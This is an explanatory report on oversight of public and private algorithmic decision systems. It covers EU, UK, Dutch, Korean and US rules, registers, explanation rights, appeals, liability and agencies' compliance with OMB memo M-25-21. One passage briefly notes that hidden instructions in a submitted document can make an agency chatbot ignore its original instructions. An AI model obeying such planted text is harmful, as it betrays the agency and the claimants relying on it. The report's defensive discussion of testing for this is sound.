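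These records still don't include errors that nobody notices, so the agency also needs to check a random sample of the claims that the model did not flag. The sample must be large when errors are rare. If 3% of unflagged claims were fraudulent, a sample of 200 would contain about six fraudulent claims, far too few to compare error rates for men and women. A sample of 5,000 would contain about 150, but investigators would have to examine about 4,850 people who had done nothing wrong. Rereading the files without contacting anyone would be less intrusive but would uncover less fraud.

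### The AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act will require testing and assessment for high-risk systems. Providers must manage risks throughout a system's life. They must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds they set beforehand. They must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions for use.

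The Act sets no minimum accuracy, and a single accuracy figure could mislead. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, a model that flags no applications is 97% accurate. The Act requires providers to examine their data for possible bias, but does not specify whether to equalise false-positive rates, precision or something else across groups.

Some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. This applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. In the assessment, deployers describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it could affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and how they will handle problems and complaints. Most private employers are exempt, even though hiring systems are high-risk.

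The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

The amendment that postponed these dates, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also changed how deployers can assess a system's impact on rights. They may now reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires. The European Commission's AI Office will write a questionnaire template, which may include an automated tool. According to *AI Omnibus*, by the civil society group ECNL, some companies had wanted to abolish the rights assessment. ECNL welcomes the decision to keep it. The AI Office could learn from the flaws in Canada's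 questionnaire, where short answers leave much unexplained and not knowing an answer can lower the risk score.

The amendment also makes it easier to test for bias. An agency can't properly check whether a model discriminates by ethnicity without knowing people's ethnicity, but EU law restricts the use of such sensitive data. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI. A welfare office that buys a fraud model can now use the exception to check for ethnic bias itself instead of relying on its supplier.

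To use sensitive data for the test, the office must show that it can't do the test with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must protect the sensitive data, keep other parties from accessing it, and delete it after correcting the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Article 4a permits deployers to use sensitive data in this way but doesn't require them to look for bias.

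Withholding the data from other parties could also make independent audits harder. Amsterdam dealt with a similar problem when data protection law prevented it from giving journalists individual records. Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to the city, whose officials ran them on the real data and returned only totals. This method lets outsiders choose the tests, but they have to trust the agency to report the results honestly.

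### Do safety institutes test decision systems?

Safety institutes in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom mainly test the most capable general-purpose models. When the UK government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said that the institute would not focus on bias.

Amsterdam would have learned nothing about Smart Check from the institutes' evaluations, because it was a small statistical model that the city had trained on its own records. The evaluations are more relevant if an agency builds a system on a general-purpose model, such as a chatbot that summarises claimants' documents. An institute might discover that hidden instructions in a document can make the chatbot ignore its original instructions, which would matter to any agency that accepts documents from the public.

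The agency would still need to find out how often the chatbot misreads a payslip, whether it makes more mistakes with handwritten letters, and whether officials notice those mistakes. The answers depend on the agency's own documents, instructions and staff. Smart Check's bias changed direction between two sets of applications to the same city, so an agency should be wary of relying on tests someone else ran on different data. Institutes could be more useful if they lent agencies their expertise, much as the National Research Council did when it reviewed the visa model.

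Canada's planned certification scheme for trustworthy AI products will have some of the same limitations. A certifier can check a hiring tool's security and documentation, whether it gives reasons for its scores, and whether the supplier allows customers to audit it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat already requires departments to keep the right to audit the proprietary systems they use. But the certifier can't know how accurate the tool will be for applicants it has never seen, or how high a score an employer will require.

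A certificate can also go out of date. If a developer retrains a model every three months, as in the visa system, each new version could have different errors. A certifier could require suppliers to repeat their tests after each change and to give customers the means to run their own. An employer that buys a certified tool should still test it on past applications before using it to reject anyone.

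## Who answers for a wrong decision, and how can it be challenged?

Testing reduces wrong decisions but never eliminates them, so people need a way to get the rest corrected. Governments promise accountability for this purpose. Political scientists, often following Mark Bovens, use the word for a relation in which one party must explain and justify what it did, and another can question it, judge its answers and impose consequences. A welfare department that describes its fraud model on a website isn't accountable for the model unless a court, regulator or other body can make it answer questions and act.

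Suppose a department refuses someone a benefit after a model flags the claim and an official agrees. The claimant may need to find out that a model was involved, get reasons, reach a person who can change the result, appeal, and obtain the money owed or compensation. Some people will give up or fail at each step. If 80% of the people with a good case who reached each step got through it, about 33% would complete all five.

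### Finding out that a system was used

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithmic systems that government bodies use. Records in the UK's register follow a common template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government made compulsory for departments in February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires departments to publish a record for any tool that interacts directly with the public or has "a significant influence" on decisions that affect people. This can include a model that only scores claims for an official. Agencies that deal with the public must also publish records, but the standard is only recommended for councils and the rest of the public sector. The requirement is government policy rather than law, and the policy names no penalty for a department that fails to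 publish.

The UK register held 59 records in May 2025, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* lists 136 records from 73 bodies. Departments met a target to publish all their relevant tools by the end of 2025, but Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* shows that the target covered only tools identified by March of that year and left out agencies.

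The Dutch register is much larger. On 5 June 2026, the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions and 513 affiliated organisations. More than half of the descriptions (757) concern algorithms that the register classes as neither high-risk AI nor "impactful"; 41 concern high-risk AI and 653 concern impactful algorithms. The Dutch total also includes municipalities, whose participation varies widely. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, while Maastricht and Zwolle had joined without publishing any and Gouda had not joined.

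Dutch publication rules also lack the force of a statute. According to *Dutch Algoritmeregister*, a guide by the software company Conduction, the cabinet has had a policy of publishing impactful algorithms since 2022, but it is still uncertain when publication will become a legal duty. In a 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the finance ministry said it planned to finish registering the tax authority's algorithms that year. The benefits agency, which now handles childcare benefits, would finish in 2026. At the time of the letter, the tax authority had dealt with 39 of its 84 impactful algorithms, according to a copy on berthub.eu.

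Auditors and campaigners have found large gaps in the Dutch algorithm register. Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* reported in February 2024, when the register had 291 entries, that the national audit office had identified dozens of predictive and possibly discriminatory algorithms in government. Some high-risk algorithms, including ones for detecting fraud, were missing from the register. That December, campaigners in Open State Foundation's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) called the promise of a complete register by 2025 unattainable. The register has grown about fivefold since February 2024, but without a reliable count of the algorithms in use, outsiders can't tell how complete it is.

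UK departments may withhold details that would help people cheat and, in rare cases, the existence of a tool. The Dutch justice ministry told the lower house of parliament that its organisations keep internal records of algorithms they can't publish, so an auditor at least has something to inspect. Australia relies on statements, compulsory since February 2025, in which each agency describes its own use of AI. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many are hard to find or uninformative.

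Claimants couldn't learn from even a complete register whether a listed tool had scored their own claims, so the decision letter has to include that information. UK law requires notice of a significant decision only if no person was meaningfully involved, so the claimant in the example might not be told about the model. The EU's AI Act is broader and will require deployers of high-risk systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that the system is being used, from December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring.

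### What counts as an explanation

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what an organisation must disclose about an automated decision. The dispute began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

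The customer asked how the assessment worked. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to provide it, and the company challenged the order in court, according to Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)*. The company lost, but the court that had to enforce the ruling did not know what would count as meaningful information.

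In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person affected can understand which personal data it used and how. A complicated formula or a list of every step in the calculation is not enough, because most people could not understand either. The court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

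A benefit claimant would learn little from being told "our model gave you a score of 83". The agency might more usefully explain that the model flagged the claim mainly because the claimant had changed address twice in six months, and would not have flagged it after a single change. The claimant could then point out that the second "change" was only a correction to a misspelt street name.

If a company thinks that explaining a decision to the person it affects would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The person therefore gets an explanation but not the algorithm itself, and a court can examine the secret material in private, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet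 Austria*. National law can't decide in advance that trade secrets always come first.

This is a sensible compromise, though customers have to trust someone else's reading of evidence they never see. The Austrian court sent its questions to the EU court in Luxembourg in early 2022 and waited about three years for answers. Few people would wait that long over a €10 contract or a week's benefit. Later applicants gain the most because they can cite the ruling in their first letter.

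The ruling concerns decisions that count as automated under the GDPR. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* links the case to the earlier SCHUFA judgment and notes that these decisions include some credit scores. A benefit refusal may fall outside the ruling if an official properly reviewed the model's flag. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by letting people ask the deployer for a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if a human made the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly serious effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

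Like the duty to notify people, Article 86 of the AI Act probably won't help claimants until December 2027, and it won't cover systems that only apply fixed rules. The Act doesn't bind the UK, where judges may take the 2025 ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

### Reviews and appeals

In the UK, someone who disagrees with a benefit decision must usually ask the department to look at it again, normally within a month, before going to a tribunal. This gives the claimant a human reviewer, but a second official who reads the same score and summary as the first may well repeat the mistake. The reviewer needs to see the original documents and hear what the claimant says about them.

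A tribunal is independent of the department and decides for itself whether the person is entitled to the benefit. A claimant with the right payslips can therefore win without knowing that the department used a model. In benefits cases, clear information about which facts the department relied on will often help a claimant more than an explanation of the algorithm.

But tribunals cannot remedy every harm. UK claimants generally cannot appeal to a tribunal when they are refused a Universal Credit advance, and a successful appeal about entitlement comes too late for someone who needed the money for last month's rent. Job applicants are in a weaker position because they have no entitlement to the job. To challenge a rejection, they usually have to show discrimination, and the best evidence is how the software treated other applicants, which only the employer and its supplier can see.

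Someone who wins an appeal normally receives the unpaid benefit, but not compensation for the cost of a high-interest loan or an eviction. Data protection law allows compensation for financial loss or distress, but the claimant has to prove that the organisation broke the law and that the breach caused the harm.

### Provider, deployer and official

Several parties may have contributed to the wrong refusal, and each can blame the others. The provider might have trained the model on biased records, the department might have set the threshold for flagging claims too low, and the official might have ignored a payslip.

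The claimant usually challenges the department first, because the law treats the official's decision as the department's own. The official may still face discipline, or take the blame for a system that someone more senior chose. The department can't excuse itself by blaming its supplier. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court held that the police were still responsible for checking for bias.

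Contracts determine how much of the cost the department can recover from the provider. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce clarifies how English law applies to new technology. Its draft statement on liability for AI called contract the "primary – and often sole" basis for dividing liability along the supply chain, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*. A contract can limit what the provider promises about the system, cap the damages the provider will pay, or make the customer cover the provider's losses.

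Suppose a council pays £100,000 a year for a fraud model, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fee. A fault in the model then costs the council £2 million in repayments and staff time. The supplier pays £100,000 and the council pays the other £1.9 million, even if the supplier could easily have found the fault. A large department might negotiate a better deal, but a small council or employer often has to accept the supplier's standard terms.

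The contract doesn't limit the claimant's rights against the council. Claims against the supplier are harder, because the claimant usually has no contract with it and English negligence law rarely compensates for purely financial loss. The law firm Freshfields summarises the taskforce's view that careless users and developers of narrow applications are more likely to be liable than developers of foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on). For example, the maker of a fraud classifier can foresee that a wrong flag will hurt someone, but the developer of a chatbot may not know that a welfare office uses it to summarise medical evidence.

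Proving who caused the harm is another obstacle. Under the usual legal test, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened otherwise. If the official might have refused the claim without the model's flag, the claimant may lose. The Law Gazette reports that the taskforce warns of possible "liability gaps" for this reason. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* describes a possible solution, in which courts would ask only whether the model "materially contributed" to the damage. The EU's abandoned directive on AI liability would have helped claimants by letting courts presume causation in some cases.

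### The Joint Committee's proposals and the case for existing law

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argues that this division of responsibility is too lenient on developers. It says they have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, which are often less powerful and less able to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee drew on ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

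The committee published its report on 14 September 2026, with 20 formal recommendations by the count in Rijo (2026), *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*. It wants a dedicated AI law that would:

- require organisations to disclose when they use a system with significant effects on people, and explain what they use it for
- make everyone in the supply chain check for risks to human rights, with duties that depend on their role and the seriousness of the risk
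- require approval before anyone supplies or uses the riskiest systems, and ban some uses entirely
- create a single independent regulator with power to impose sanctions.

The committee also wants stronger rules on automated decisions. In its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it says that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful involvement.

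These changes would help the claimant in the opening example, because the department would have to mention the model and the supplier would have to look for bias before selling it. The proposed regulator would also give people one place to raise concerns, but it would not necessarily have the power to overturn a refusal, and the committee has not drafted the bill. The committee also proposes banning the development of very powerful AI systems that could cause widespread harm or escape human control. Disagreement over that ban could delay the much less controversial protections for benefit claimants and job applicants.

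The UK government had argued for relying on existing law. In evidence recorded by Parliament in February 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said legal responsibilities were the same whether an organisation used AI, linear regression or another statistical method. Data protection, equality and human rights law already apply to all these methods.

Relying on existing law has considerable advantages. A claimant doesn't have to prove that a system counts as AI, and regulators who understand lending or employment can apply rules they already know. The facial recognition case succeeded under ordinary equality law. The taskforce found that English law can also resolve most private disputes over AI without special legislation, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*. The taskforce's statement isn't law, but English judges have adopted its earlier statements.

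However, at least 13 existing regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI and none specialises in it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Regulators told a committee of MPs that they needed more money and closer cooperation. The committee also found that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block those with unacceptable risks.

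Narayan and the committee can both be right, because his argument is about which laws apply, and much of the committee's complaint is that people can't get the evidence they need to use those laws. Parliament could require departments to disclose any statistical model that influences a decision, whether or not it is AI. This would fit the minister's principle and meet one of the committee's main demands.

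The government's response was due by 14 November 2026. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December, representatives of ten organisations complained that it had not appeared. Another group of MPs had meanwhile listed inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which mainly concerns the most advanced models.

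### What can each body order?

A claimant who wins a case before one body may still need another to deal with the rest of the problem. Powers differ between countries but usually follow this pattern.

| Body | What it examines | What it can usually order | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court or tribunal | Whether a decision or policy was lawful, or whether someone is entitled to a benefit | Cancel or replace a decision, declare a policy unlawful, sometimes award compensation | Someone has to bring a case |
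| Ombudsman | Complaints of unfair or incompetent administration | Nothing binding, but it can recommend an apology, payment or change of practice | The agency can refuse |
| National auditor | How well an agency manages its systems and money | Nothing in individual cases, but it can publish findings and report to parliament | It has no power to correct decisions |
| Data protection authority | Whether an organisation uses personal data lawfully | Disclosure, changes to the processing, a halt to it, or a fine | It can't grant the benefit |

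Ombudsmen are cheap to use and can look into delays or rude treatment that no court would consider, but they depend on the government's cooperation. In December 2024 the UK government accepted the parliamentary ombudsman's finding that the Department for Work and Pensions had been too slow to write to women about changes to their state pension age, but refused to pay the compensation the ombudsman recommended. An ombudsman can also reach the wrong conclusion if an agency withholds documents, as happened in Australia during the Robodebt scheme.

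Auditors can examine a system without waiting for a complaint. This matters when the people harmed by a system don't know about it, as with a model that puts some applications at the back of the queue. Those applicants might never go to court over the delay, but an auditor with access to the data could compare waiting times across groups.

A data protection authority can act on a single complaint and on the system behind it. In the Austrian case, it ordered an explanation for one customer, and it could also have ordered changes to unlawful processing that affected every customer. Its powers are strongest when the problem comes from misuse of data. If a department processes accurate data lawfully but misreads benefits law, the claimant needs to appeal to a tribunal.

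### Correcting one case or all of them

A software fault can affect thousands of people, but an appeal normally corrects only one decision. Suppose a fault underpays 10,000 people by £500 each. If 5% of them appeal and 80% of those win, the department corrects 400 cases and keeps the £4.8 million it owes the other 9,600 people. Those who appeal aren't necessarily the ones who lost the most, because appealing takes time, confidence and often help from an adviser.

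Robodebt continued for years because the department could lose individual appeals without having to reconsider similar debts. A higher court can set a precedent that binds a department in future cases, but that doesn't always correct past decisions. In the UK, if a court finds that the Department for Work and Pensions has misinterpreted benefits law, other claimants can generally get arrears only from the date of the ruling.

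Group claims are one alternative, and Robodebt's victims won settlements this way. EU countries must let approved organisations sue businesses on behalf of groups of consumers, including over breaches of the GDPR and the AI Act. That could help people wrongly rejected by a lender's model, but it does little for benefit claimants, because a welfare office isn't acting as a business. Group claims over personal data are difficult in the UK, where the Supreme Court in 2021 blocked a claim against Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users, partly because the harm to each person would have needed separate proof.

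Another approach is to make the agency find everyone affected. If the system uses fixed rules, the agency can correct the fault, rerun the old cases and pay the difference. This is harder with a learned model. Rerunning the cases through a corrected version identifies people it would not have flagged, but someone would have to reopen their files, because some of their claims may have been invalid and officials may have refused others for unrelated reasons.

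Either method requires the agency to keep records of the data it used, the system version, the output and what the official did with it. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. That may be long enough for one person's appeal, but it is probably too short for investigating a scheme like Robodebt, which ran for more than four years.

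A mass correction also identifies people who gained from the fault. If the agency demands the money back, they pay for its mistake, possibly years after spending the money. England's 2020 exam grades are a rare example of a quick correction that avoided this, because Ofqual already had teachers' grades to use instead and lowered nobody's result.

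## Are the safeguards binding, and do governments keep to them?

Some safeguards are binding, but as of December 2026, few are both in force and backed by penalties. The EU has passed the strictest duties but has postponed most of them until the end of 2027. South Korea's duties have applied since January 2026, but its government is generally not fining companies that ignore them. The US government ordered its agencies to protect people or stop using the systems in question, but when the deadline passed, several had published no evidence of doing either. Australia dropped a plan for mandatory rules and relies mainly on older laws.

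### The EU's postponement

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply to hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before.

In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators blame the delay on late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities to enforce the AI Act. They feared that keeping the original date would raise costs by more than they could justify. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, also describes standards as a major reason.

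Standards matter because the Act sets only general requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A standard can specify which tests engineers should run and what they should record, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies with the Act. Without standards, each provider has to decide what is appropriate without knowing whether regulators will agree.

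Digital rights groups such as EDRi opposed the wider package of changes as a retreat from existing protections. The official reason for the delay is weaker for some duties than for others. A bank doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that AI helped assess their loans, or to train the employee who oversees the system, yet the amendment postpones these duties along with the technical ones. Separating them would sometimes have been awkward, because employers can't follow a supplier's instructions for use before the supplier has to write them. But legislators could have left the duty to inform people on its original schedule, since it depends on very little else.

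The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, unless legislators vote for another delay. In the preamble, they urge the European Commission to have guidance and standards ready in time to avoid a further delay.

### Systems already on the market

Many older systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties for longer, and some may be exempt permanently. The duties apply to a system that was on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Later copies of an unchanged system are also exempt, because the relevant date is when the supplier first sold or put into service a system of that type and model.

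Suppose a company starts selling a CV-scoring tool in November 2027. It can sell the same tool to new customers in 2029, and neither the company nor those customers will have the Act's high-risk duties. A competitor that launches an equivalent tool in January 2028 must comply with them in full.

Exempting older products means companies don't have to reassess everything they sell at once. However, software doesn't wear out as machines do, so it can stay in use for as long as someone maintains it. The exemption also gives suppliers a reason to leave old designs alone. If the company in the example discovered that its tool marked down women, it could keep the exemption by doing nothing, whereas a thorough redesign might bring the tool under the Act. Regulators will have to decide how much retraining counts as a significant change to a model's design.

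Public authorities and their suppliers must make older high-risk systems, such as a welfare office's fraud model, comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. A private lender with an old credit model has no such deadline, so someone it refuses a loan in 2031 might have no right to an explanation under the AI Act, although data protection law would still apply.

### South Korea's grace period

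South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has applied since 22 January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" AI, a category similar to the EU's high-risk one. The high-impact areas include public services, the assessment of school pupils, hiring and loan screening, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

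*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, describes companies' duties for high-impact AI systems. A company must provide a "meaningful explanation" of a system's results, including the main criteria behind them and a summary of the training data. It must also have a plan to protect users, arrange for human intervention and supervision, and document what it does to make the system safe. It need only "make efforts" to assess the effects on fundamental rights, so a company that tried and failed to complete an assessment might still comply.

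South Korea's penalties are small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The EU can fine companies that breach its duties on high-risk AI up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Even in Korea, the science ministry is generally deferring both fines and fact-finding investigations for at least a year, according to the US International Trade Administration. The exceptions are cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Companies can get advice from a help desk in the meantime. A discriminatory hiring tool might qualify for an exception, but without investigations the ministry may not find out about it.

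*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, criticises the government for delaying the law's consequences and narrowing its reach. It quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* reports a complaint that the government's decree treats some organisations that use AI as "users", who have no duties. If an employer falls into this group, the law would bind the company that supplies its hiring software but not the employer.

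Businesses complain that the law is unclear. In November 2026, 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that the lawyer Kang Ji-won had criticized the law because companies could not tell who had which duties. Kang also said the law lacks adequate procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating people when an AI system acts on its own and causes harm.

The grace period is due to end in January 2027, but officials said from the start that they might extend it, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* (김, 2026) reports that the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked for an extension in December. The federation argues that the government should not fine companies before settling the detailed criteria. That is a fair objection to fines but a weaker reason to delay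 investigations, which could help the ministry find where the criteria are unclear.

### The US order to federal agencies

The US has no equivalent federal statute, but its government has given its own agencies detailed orders. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which is Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It covers high-impact AI, defined as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies that use such systems must follow seven minimum practices:

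1. Test the system before launch in a way that reflects real conditions.
2. Complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the system for harm and for changes in performance.
4. Train the staff who use it to interpret its output and act on it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
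6. Give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were applying these safeguards. They had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply. National strategies rarely include such a rule.

The memorandum doesn't cover private employers or lenders, or AI in national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from the minimum practices. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so an American version of Robodebt could fall outside it. It creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't sue an agency simply for ignoring it.

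Most of the seven practices date from the Biden administration. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced, required minimum practices for AI that affected rights or safety. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply, though they could request extensions. They therefore had about two years to prepare before April 2026.

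### The deadline of 3 April 2026

The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* compares their answers with the inventories of AI uses that they must publish. The table shows what some of them had reported by then.

| Agency | High-impact uses around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all compliance fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
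| Labor | Listed one, a tool that removes personal information; said it had paused or ended anything that did not comply |
| NASA | Said its single use had proper safeguards, but listed monitoring as unfinished and independent review as not done |
| State | Retired one; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one; had not met all the requirements for another |
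| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Published no update |

Veterans Affairs provides the best evidence that the order had an effect. It had far more deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, than the other agencies in the table that published updates, and it withdrew four. However, agencies fill in the inventories themselves, and the independent reviewer also works for the agency, so outsiders can see that a test took place but not whether it was any good.

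An agency may reclassify a use without trying to evade the safeguards. Energy reclassified uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, including Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot. An agency that labels a general writing aid high-impact has probably been too cautious. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system, which may also have been harmless. The agency revised its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) again on 4 May.

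#### Homeland Security's late update

Immigration officers at the US Department of Homeland Security use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by comparing their faces or fingerprints with government records. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that officers had used the app since May 2025, but that in January 2026 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not finished an impact assessment, set up a fail-safe or created a way to appeal.

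The department published its update in July, more than three months late. The update generally filled in the missing information on high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, asked what happened between April and July. If a system did not comply in April, the department should have switched it off until it complied. The public record doesn't show whether that happened.

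ICE retired two systems that made judgments about people. One, the Hurricane Score, had been used since 2019 to rate immigrants outside detention from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The other used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' CVs. ICE had started using it in January 2026, while testing and an impact assessment were still under way. These retirements may be a success for the memorandum, but ICE gave no public reason for them. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, guessed that the Hurricane Score had not been very useful.

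#### The Justice Department

FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department had still not published an update in August. The department's January inventory listed 50 FBI uses, including nine deployed high-impact uses, none of which had met any of the requirements. The bureau's head of AI said in August that it had approved 139 uses. The FBI said it would include the additions in its next annual inventory.

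The FBI may have done more work on safeguards than it has disclosed. It says a review board tests each use, but without an updated inventory, outsiders cannot tell whether the nine systems comply or whether officials have switched any off. OMB can demand this information, but people the FBI has investigated with these systems cannot use the memorandum to demand it.

### What counts as high-impact?

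An agency can avoid all seven practices if it decides that a system isn't high-impact. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume are high-impact, including many in law enforcement and healthcare. But an official can document why a particular system doesn't meet the definition, usually because its output isn't "a principal basis" for a decision.

In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security classed 51 of its active AI uses as high-impact and exempted another 46 that it had first presumed to be high-impact. One of the exempted tools, ELITE, uses generative AI to help ICE's deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department argued that ELITE's output was limited to address data and was not a principal basis for any significant decision. However, those addresses may determine which homes officers visit.

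Health and Human Services reported nearly 450 AI uses, the most of any department, and classed two as high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’ It stands out* compares that share with 23% at Homeland Security, 36% at Justice and 59% at Veterans Affairs. The health department removed the label from a system that extracts information about the parents of children separated from their families at the border. The previous year's inventory had listed the system as affecting safety. The department said the system only extracted key facts and checked that records were complete. That description is plausible, but a mistake in those facts could still delay efforts to follow up on a separated child.

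Another of the department's planned tools would "do the first cut at scoring" essays by applicants for health service scholarships. The department did not list it as presumed high-impact. If staff read only the high-scoring essays, the tool would in effect reject the other applicants.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it can be hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. Under that test, the scholarship tool would clearly count. The EU's approach is closer to Friedler's, since the Commission's draft guidelines treat a system that only flags benefit applications for a human to check as high-risk. But a broad test also covers trivial tools, which could leave agencies with less time to examine the dangerous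 ones.

The EU also lets providers exempt some systems in the Act's high-risk categories that pose no significant risk. A provider must document its reasons before selling the system, register it in a public EU database, and show the assessment to regulators on request. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

The US memorandum similarly requires agencies to publish a summary of each exemption and the reasons for it, as far as the law and government policy allow. Homeland Security did not always do so. In July, Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without explaining why, and deleted what it had published about the tool's safeguards. The department did explain another downgrade, saying that a visa database worked as an advanced search function.

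#### Pilots and waivers

Pilot projects are exempt from the minimum practices if they are small and temporary, the agency's chief AI officer approves them, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. People should also be able to opt out when possible. In July, ICE reclassified a tool that captures and analyses number plates as a pilot, although it had been in operation since September 2025 and drivers can hardly opt out of it. ICE gave no reason and deleted the entries on safeguards, all of which were marked "in-progress".

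A chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. FedScoop found that few agencies were using waivers around the deadline. The Department of Energy had one for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the tool wasn't high-impact.

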